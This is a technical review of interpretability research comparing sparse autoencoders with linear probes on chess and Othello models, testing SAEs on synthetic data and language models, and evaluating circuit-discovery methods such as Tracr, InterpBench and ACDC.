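| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
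|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An SAE can score well on reconstruction and poorly on coverage if it splits a property among several directions. For example, if a knight is on f3 in 100 positions, five directions might each be active in a different 20 of them and in no other positions. Each direction would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its F1 score, and the coverage for this property, would be 0.33. Reconstruction would still be perfect, because every position with the knight activates one of the five. Karvonen and colleagues found many directions like this, such as one for a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

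The gap in coverage for Othello may be smaller than it looks. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, point out that the code for this measure skips empty squares, so it scores only 128 of the 192 properties but still divides by 192. No SAE can therefore score above 0.667. If the published SAE score of 0.52 has the same limit, the corrected figure is about 0.78. The probe's 0.99 can't have come from the same calculation, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. This problem doesn't affect reconstruction scores, but the choice of SAE does. Cao and colleagues compared eight types with similar numbers of active directions and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94.

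Reconstructing the board also requires some labels, because Karvonen and colleagues needed 1,000 labelled games to work out what each direction meant. An analyst of a language model would have to guess those meanings. However, known boards make it possible to detect differences between SAEs that the usual label-free measures miss. Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 directions improved both board measures but made no difference on the usual ones.

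### What the move list gives away

Training SAEs and probes on an untrained model shows which properties can be read from the moves without any learned computation. Karvonen and colleagues ran this control for several chess properties. The table gives F1 scores for linear probes and reconstruction scores for the best SAE.

| Property | Probe, trained | Probe, untrained | SAE, trained | SAE, untrained |
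|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

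The SAE's score of 0.97 for queens is almost no evidence of what the model learned, because an SAE on a model with random weights scores 0.95. Queens tend to disappear as the game goes on, and castling has its own notation in the list of moves, so both are easy to predict from the move number or the text. The results for check and en passant are much better evidence.

For the same reason, Karvonen and colleagues didn't score pieces still on their starting squares. An SAE on the first layer, where the model has computed very little of the board state, scored 0.01 without these pieces and 0.52 with them.

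The SAE does about as well as the probe on some properties and much worse on others. The probe also does poorly on forks and pins, which the model may not represent linearly or at all. The SAE's failure on "can give check" is clearer, since the probe shows that the information is there.

### How the model works out the board

A transformer can't easily update the board after every move, as a person would, because the first layer at a later position can't read a board that the last layer finished at an earlier one. Othello-GPT has only 8 layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it has to work out each board largely from the list of moves.

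A probe can easily tell whether a square is empty. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the identities of past moves to the current position. For a given move, these heads write a vector that points almost directly away from the "empty" direction for that square (average cosine similarity −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite). After this attention step, a probe can tell empty from filled squares 98.9 percent of the time. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the relative labels.

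Colours are much harder to compute. In 2024, researchers traced this computation and concluded that the model most likely uses a bag of heuristics, like the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe for arithmetic. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responds if the last move was A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also describes this rule. The rule is right if the opponent's move at A4 captured that row, but the neuron also responds in some cases where this is wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The model's representation of a square often changes back and forth between layers before it settles.

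Later layers use the board state to compute which moves are legal. To find out what the neurons in these layers do, Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree for each one. Each tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active its neuron will be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

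Singh and colleagues tested these explanations by removing neurons. A move can be legal because of any of several lines, such as a diagonal or a row. They removed the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one line. The move's probability then fell by at least 90 percent in 29 percent of positions where only that line made the move legal, and in 9 percent of positions where only another line did. The trees evidently identify neurons that matter, but in most cases the model still gave the move a reasonable probability, so it must have other ways to find the move.

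The model doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a rough rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions as expected in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the model uses both the board and a rough rule.

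The model's training data also affects how well its board tracks the game. Cao and colleagues cite work on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This version predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board.

### Two games in one model

If the model really represents the board in units of squares, those units might persist when the rules change. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, a move removes the trapped discs and only has to be next to one of the player's own discs. A third keeps the usual rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

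The models mostly used the same internal representation of the board for both games. Chawla and colleagues edited this representation in one game with directions from a probe trained on the other, and this worked nearly as well as using a probe trained on the same game. In the scrambled game, the two sets of directions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but rotating the activation space once at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. Rotating random directions to fit one another gives only 0.68, so the shared structure isn't an artefact of the method.

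The same list of moves can be legal in both ordinary Othello and a variant that flips fewer discs, but lead to different boards. The model handles this with a small circuit in layers 4 and 5. An MLP writes extra information about the squares where the two boards differ, and an attention head passes it on. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, 48 percent went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. When Chawla and colleagues steered the circuit, that share changed to either 68 or 1 percent.

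Long move lists that are legal in both the ordinary game and the variant that deletes discs are extremely rare. On these lists, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99 percent accurate, but a probe for the variant's board was only 67 percent accurate, because the model had mostly stopped tracking that board. A probe trained with the right labels can therefore still fail if the model doesn't compute the variable.

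### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues compared labelled and label-free methods on a different task, detecting illegal moves in a game. They replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one. The new move was either on an occupied square, on an empty square where it trapped nothing, or legal only for the other player.

A linear probe trained with labels distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. It was worse at identifying the broken rule, correctly classifying 78 percent of moves as "legal" or one of three types of violation.

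The label-free detector measures how far the activation moves from one turn to the next:

step length at move t = ‖activation at t − activation at t − 1‖

The method compares the length of each step in the raw activations with the usual length at that point in legal games. It then averages these differences over the four steps starting at the suspected move and compares the result with the average over the four steps before it. Illegal moves tend to make the steps shorter, and the method detected them with an AUROC of 0.68. Measuring the steps along an SAE's directions instead raised the AUROC to 0.75 for the best of the eight SAE types.

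The SAE helped, but the probe was still far better. The variable here isn't a single square, so the way coverage scores squares can't fully explain the probe's advantage. The label-free detector also had less help than an SAE usually gets, because no analyst inspected the directions for ones related to legality.

### Known variables or the wrong units?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that a probe is trained on labels for the board state and an SAE isn't. Othello-GPT provides strong evidence for this. Changing the probe's labels from black and white to mine and theirs raised accuracy from about 75 to over 99 percent, with the same activations and the same type of probe. The probe succeeded because the researchers knew the game and guessed well how the model represents the board. A test that scores an SAE on the variables the probe was trained on will therefore favour the probe.

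The other explanation, that squares aren't the units the model itself uses, is hard to believe in its strong form, because adding the direction for one square changes the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. Singh and colleagues also removed the directions for each square from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes did no better than chance, so the model has no second linear copy of the board that it might be using instead. A model trained on two games also uses the same board representation for both.

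A weaker form is much more plausible. The model stores squares along separate directions, but many of its neurons respond to combinations of squares, such as a line that makes a move legal. An SAE's training objective also favours combinations, because it penalises the sum of the strengths of the directions used. Suppose three squares often have the same state, their directions are at right angles, and each has strength 1. Using three separate directions adds 3 to that sum. A single direction that combines all three rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √3, or about 1.73. If the combination is common enough, the SAE lowers its penalty by giving the combination its own direction, even though the model stores the squares separately.

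SAEs also suit board squares poorly because they rely on the assumption that only a few variables are active at a time. Every square is always mine, theirs or empty, so describing a position square by square takes 64 active directions. The SAEs did very well on check and en passant, which are absent from most positions, with coverage of 1.00 and 0.90 respectively. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the SAEs that Cao and colleagues compared had between 184 and 260 directions active at once, more than the 64 needed to describe the board.

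If this is right, Othello may make SAEs look worse than they would on text, where most concepts are absent from most sentences. But Othello also gives SAEs an advantage they lack on text, because researchers can interpret combinations of squares by checking them against the rules. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis on a smaller version of the game, matched SAE directions to simple descriptions of the board. In layer 0, 36 percent of directions had a nearly perfect match, but only 7 percent did in layer 5. Although the game's rules are simple, the thesis attributes the failures mainly to missing descriptions rather than to the decision trees that combined them.

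The two methods may complement each other. Karvonen and colleagues found that the interpretable SAE directions usually describe the board relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned". They expected this from earlier work on probes. But if someone had trained SAEs on Othello-GPT in 2022, they might have learned from the directions to use the labels "mine" and "theirs", which were all the linear probes lacked.

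## Do sparse autoencoder results on synthetic data predict results on language models?

When researchers test an SAE on a model trained to play a board game, they know the variables but have to work out which directions the model uses for them. With synthetic data, they choose the directions themselves and can check whether the SAE finds them. They can also make sure that only a few features are on at a time, which is never true of a game board. But these tests help people choose a method for language models only if SAEs behave similarly on those models.

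### The toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Their input x is a list of feature strengths. Each feature is zero most of the time, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

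h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two features with the most weight when the features were never zero. When each feature was zero 90 percent of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds cos 72° = 0.31 of its strength to its neighbour's reading. A negative bias can cancel this, and ReLU then returns zero. If both neighbours are active, the reading rises to 0.62 and the same bias no longer cancels it.

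If language models do something similar, each activation is the sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Finding such a set from examples is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning, and SAEs are a practical way to attempt it on millions of activations. However, Elhage and colleagues made the features in the toy model sparse and independent, so the model shows what a network does with such features but not whether a language model's features are like that.

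### Scoring recovery

An SAE rebuilds an activation x as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

The encoder computes the strengths z from x, and the decoder contains the directions d. A direction together with its strength is called a latent. In the original version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where the strengths can't be negative and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Newer types limit the number of active latents in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK does this across a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE also has to rebuild the activation from only its first few latents, so these tend to represent general concepts.

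Researchers usually report explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. With synthetic data, they can also measure how well the SAE recovers the true features. For each true feature, they find the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, and may count the feature as found if the similarity is above 0.8. A stricter version pairs each latent with a different feature. The F1 score then measures how closely each latent's activity matches that of its feature.

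An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when it has learned the wrong features. For example, it can give a common combination of features its own direction, as seems to happen with board squares.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Earlier synthetic tests of SAEs typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. They added about 20 of these directions together to make each activation. The features were independent, and the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active.

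In one version, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common feature could be on 6 percent of the time and the rarest about 3 times in a million.

| SAE type | Features found, equal frequencies | Features found, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three types that failed still explained about 67 percent of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained 71 percent, although TopK found about five times as many features as the others.

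The unequal frequencies explain much of this. The most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activations, and the rarer half account for less than 1 percent. An SAE can therefore miss the rarer half of the features and lose almost no explained variance.

The test also crowds unusually many features into 100 dimensions. Random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about ±0.1. With 20 features active at strength 1, the projection onto an inactive feature's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45. By this rough calculation, about 40 inactive features would have projections above 1, the usual strength of an active one. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so features have more room. But TopK found nearly all the directions when frequencies were equal, so crowding alone can't explain why the others failed. Korznikov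 and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to reach.

### Random baselines on language models

Nobody has a list of true features for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with baselines whose training they had restricted. One baseline had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. Another could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had a fixed random encoder and learned only its thresholds and decoder.

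They used scores common in SAE research. In sparse probing, a classifier has to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from one or a few latents. In causal editing, researchers transfer latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now gives Japan as Paris's country but still gives French as its language. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

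| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also measured automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one with nearly random directions scored 0.88.

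Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They take the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline matches the SAEs on all of them. Across two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The baseline that keeps latents near random starting directions can also learn a lot. A latent that tilts as far as the rule allows can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction, while random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02 with any feature. However, the baseline's latents almost certainly can't line up exactly with a given feature.

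The fixed baselines are better evidence that the scores are lenient. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B in this study had 73,728 latents, some of which will probably correlate with a concept by chance. Frozen versions of TopK also did nearly as well as the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple set-up. That doesn't follow, because if we can't tell from these scores whether an SAE has found the true features, they aren't evidence that TopK failed to find them.

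### Adding correlation and hierarchy

Synthetic data with independent features leaves out the relationships between real concepts. Every pig is a mammal, for example, so an SAE with a latent for each should activate both on text about pigs. But it can activate one fewer latent by building the mammal direction into the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent off. Researchers call this feature absorption, and someone who used the mammal latent to find text about mammals would miss text about pigs.

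*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures, including absorption, and found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other types but did best on absorption and four other measures.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces synthetic data with relations of this sort. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a few features are much more common than the rest. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be on only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's children can be on at a time. Some features are also correlated. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model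 has features.

Several patterns from language models also appeared on this data:

- Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best but reconstructed activations poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly.
- The best SAE had an average F1 score of about 0.88 as a detector of single features, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features.
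- Allowing more latents to be active increased recall but lowered precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also discovered that Matching Pursuit SAEs use accidental overlaps between directions to fit the unexplained part of an activation. This type of SAE picks the direction that best fits what remains of the activation, subtracts it, and repeats. When they reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the directions overlap more, explained variance fell for the other types of SAE but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though it recovered features less well.

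People already knew that these SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on language models, and this experiment suggests why. Researchers couldn't run it on a language model because they can't change the overlap between features there while keeping everything else the same.

However, Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking when they trained their own SAEs on the same SynthSAEBench data. Matryoshka came last of four types. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK, a type that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included. The teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also changed Matryoshka training to reduce the number of latents that almost never activate. Researchers should check that a synthetic result holds on the same data with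 other settings before asking whether it holds on a language model.

### Can the standard scores recognise a good SAE?

Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared each SAE's scores with how well it recovered the features. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features.

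Two scores were poor measures of recovery, including spurious correlation removal (SCR). For SCR, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man, then remove the gender-linked latents and measure how much better the classifier recognises the profession. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin removed 500 latents instead of the usual 10, SAEs with better recovery tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

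For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), researchers remove the latents linked to one class, such as nurses, and check whether this harms the nurse classifier more than the classifiers for other classes. At the usual setting, TPP had almost no correlation with recovery. When 500 latents were removed on Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer.

Sparse probing was more reliable, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 on one set of tasks. But it hardly distinguished good SAEs from mediocre ones when each concept was a single feature. Probes using 16 latents were more than 99 percent accurate for nearly every SAE, although the SAEs' recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

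Chanin then made two damaged versions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One had a shuffled decoder, so its latents were active on the right text but added the wrong directions. The other had random weights and about as many active latents as the original.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, standard datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger collection | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
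| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to the first three scores because they depend only on the encoder. This also makes the results with fixed random directions less surprising, since those SAEs still had trained encoders. SCR and TPP did detect the damage, but they may still rank working SAEs in the wrong order.

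These problems weaken the evidence that SynthSAEBench agrees with language models. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five measures on Gemma-2-2B, two of which were SCR and TPP. Chanin did not audit the other three, which were causal editing, sparse probing and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, a smaller language model. They suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less well. If results differ this much between two language models, synthetic data can't predict the results on both unless it represents the difference between them.

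Researchers can't measure recovery on language models, but they can check whether two SAEs learn the same latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of latents closely matched between the two, compared with 29 percent between SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens. As on synthetic data, good reconstruction is weak evidence of which features an SAE has learned. Both SAEs may still have learned real features, since each could have found a different part of a very large set.

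### Simple probes on language models

A more practical test is whether SAEs help with tasks people already want to do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they trained five standard types of classifier on a language model's activations, and logistic regression on SAE latents. They then tested whether a researcher who picks the method that does best on validation data would get better final results with SAEs as an option.

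With plenty of data, this researcher would choose an SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, but found no average improvement in any of these cases. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99), but scored 0.64 on a French translation of the text.

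Weak baselines had made SAEs look better. When the SAE probes could use every token in a prompt and the ordinary probes only the last one, the SAE probes won on 19.6 percent of datasets. This fell to 8.7 percent once the ordinary probes could use every token too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

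In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety-related task. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

An SAE that loses to a probe may still have found the right features. On SynthSAEBench, whose synthetic data fits the assumptions behind SAEs exactly, probes trained on labels had an F1 score of 0.974, so even a perfect SAE could do only slightly better. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage. Their results are much stronger evidence that people with labels should start with a probe than that SAEs find the wrong features.

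### Transformers with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs can get similar automated interpretability scores whether the transformer is trained or has random weights. This is troubling for people without labels.

This is probably because a random transformer still turns different words into different activations. An SAE could find a latent that is active on the word "Tuesday", and a language model could easily describe it. The description would be correct, but it would be about the text rather than anything the transformer had learned.

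SAEs on an untrained chess model gave the opposite result, revealing almost nothing about the board beyond what is easy to guess from the list of moves. The position of the pieces has to be computed from the moves, which a random network doesn't do, whereas the words of a text are already in the input.

The difference therefore depends on both the type of data and what researchers ask the SAE to find. A fairer control on text would use something a model has to compute, such as the answer to "36 + 59 =", which SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights should fail to find. This control is easy in chess because researchers can label thousands of positions for properties that don't appear in the list of moves.

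### Does more realistic synthetic data help?

Simple synthetic tests made SAEs look good partly because they had few features per dimension and made every feature equally common. The TopK SAE's feature recovery fell from 99.9 to 43 percent when only the feature frequencies changed. In these tests, researchers also knew how many latents the SAE needed and how many should be active, which nobody knows for a language model.

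Correlation seems to matter less, at least in the form Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used, and they think overlap and hierarchy had larger effects. Stronger correlation raised explained variance for most types of SAE and slightly lowered their F1 scores.

All of these datasets still give each feature a single direction. Llama represents the months in a circle, which takes at least two directions, and an SAE might split the circle into twelve latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this limitation and say that researchers don't know what number of features or what degree of correlation and hierarchy would be realistic.

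The patterns that SynthSAEBench reproduces were all already known, and it includes hierarchy and correlation because earlier research had shown that these cause problems for SAEs. Reproducing known problems is useful for studying them, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The main pattern, with Matryoshka best at recovery and Matching Pursuit best at reconstruction, is more convincing because it held across different settings. Other results are less stable. In Chanin's audit, the correlation between SCR and recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the synthetic data.

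A better test would be to improve an SAE on synthetic data and then see whether the same change helps on a language model. The new way of training Matryoshka SAEs would be a good candidate, because it improved recovery on SynthSAEBench.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a more modest claim for their benchmark, that an SAE which fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. This is reasonable if the synthetic data isn't harder for an SAE than a language model's activations. They estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The overlap is more than twice as large in the test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, so failing that test is weaker evidence that an SAE will fail on a language model.

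### The case for SAEs

Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs are meant to suggest what to look for, which the comparison with probes doesn't test. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences in a dataset for judging grammar. Its activations often conflicted with the dataset's labels, and many of the sentences it was active on really were ungrammatical. A vote among three language models differed from the dataset's labels on 25 percent of 1,000 sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

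The researchers later discovered that logistic regression could also have revealed the errors in the dataset. But SAEs have a practical advantage because many latents already have descriptions online, and a single probe can't be divided into separate concepts in the same way. The paper also cites three earlier successes, in which SAEs helped researchers remove bias from a classifier, find unwanted features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each was a single example, and the baselines varied in quality.

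Some apparent faults of SAEs may reflect real properties of language models. Many SAEs have latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, and some on more than half, although the method is supposed to find sparse features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these latents represent real features, such as a token's position in the text. If so, the assumption that every feature is sparse is wrong, and an SAE that found only sparse features would miss some real ones.

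Researchers can also test a latent before they rely on it, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 with another. That test doesn't require the rest of the dictionary to be right.

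## Do circuit-finding methods tested on models with known circuits work on language models?

Synthetic feature vectors let researchers check whether an SAE has found the right directions, but no model computes anything with those vectors. To test a circuit-finding method, researchers need a model that computes something, and they need to know which of its components perform the computation. They have built such models by writing the weights directly from a program and by training a network to follow a circuit they chose beforehand.

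### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does, and others select some positions and average their values, as an attention head does. In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

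Their main example calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, the compiled model works as follows.

| Step in the program | Part of the transformer | Result at the four positions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark each x with 1 and other tokens with 0 | First MLP | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Select the current position and all earlier ones | Attention weights in the second attention layer | 1, 2, 3 and 4 positions selected |
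| Average the marks over the selected positions | Output of the same attention head | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The compiler first turns the program into a graph of operations and lists every value each variable can take. It then builds an MLP or attention head for each operation, assigns these to layers and writes out the weights. The MLP here is a lookup table. In the attention head, the selected positions score so much higher than the rest that they share almost all the weight, almost equally. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and are included only because every block must have both parts.

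Compiled models look very different from trained transformers. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream. The x-counting model worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but it did not match the original internally, so the program no longer described the model exactly. The compressed model seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, while the original used a separate dimension for each position.

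### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow circuits they had specified. For 85 of them the circuit came from a compiled program, and the last follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The researchers first decide which component of the new network will play the role of each component in the circuit. Training then has three goals:

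- The network should give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- Patching an assigned component with its activation from another input should change the answer exactly as it does in the compiled model.
- Patching an unassigned component should leave the answer unchanged.

Earlier researchers trained networks without the third goal. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, components outside the circuit did some of the computation, even though the networks passed the second test perfectly.

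The resulting weights look much more natural than compiled ones. In the x-counting task, one MLP matrix had nearly the same weight distribution as in an ordinarily trained network. The models also behaved more like ordinary networks in a circuit search. When Gupta and colleagues removed the components that the search rejected at various thresholds, the models' accuracy correlated with that of ordinary networks at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled models.

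### Searching for a circuit

The search they used is Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed to replace patching experiments that people had done by hand. It needs prompts that show a behaviour and corrupted prompts that don't. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", for example, GPT-2 Small continues with a number above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the starting year gives the model no reason to avoid any ending. ACDC then goes as follows:

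1. Represent the model as a graph in which attention heads and MLPs are joined by connections.
2. Start at the output. Pick one incoming connection and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). If the replacement raises it by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
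4. After testing every connection into the output, do the same for the earlier components, working back to the input.

On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, and people had already found all 68 by hand.

Testing connections one at a time is slow, since each one requires another run of the model. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

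estimated effect = (corrupted activation − original activation) × gradient of the score

The gradient measures how the score, such as a difference between two logits, responds to a very small change in the activation. An estimate based on it can be badly wrong when the change is large. Suppose a component's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score equals the activation up to a maximum of 1. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the score is flat at 3, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

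Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. At 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradients are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2. The estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6, closer to the true effect of −1. One version of the method blends the two prompts' activations at each layer. Another version, which needs less compute, blends only their inputs.

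A third approach, subnetwork probing, trains a mask that selects which of the model's components or connections to keep. The training loss penalises both the number it keeps and any change in the model's predictions.

### Scores on compiled and trained models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled programs, the x-counting program and one that reverses a list. ACDC did poorly on both when they replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but it found both whole circuits at any threshold when they replaced activations with zeros.

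Setting components to zero probably worked so well on compiled models because their unused parts output zero anyway. It can be misleading in InterpBench, where one program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. In the network trained to follow that program, setting a component outside the circuit to zero changed the answer 75 percent of the time in the median case. Tuning ACDC on compiled models would therefore have led to the wrong setting for these more natural ones.

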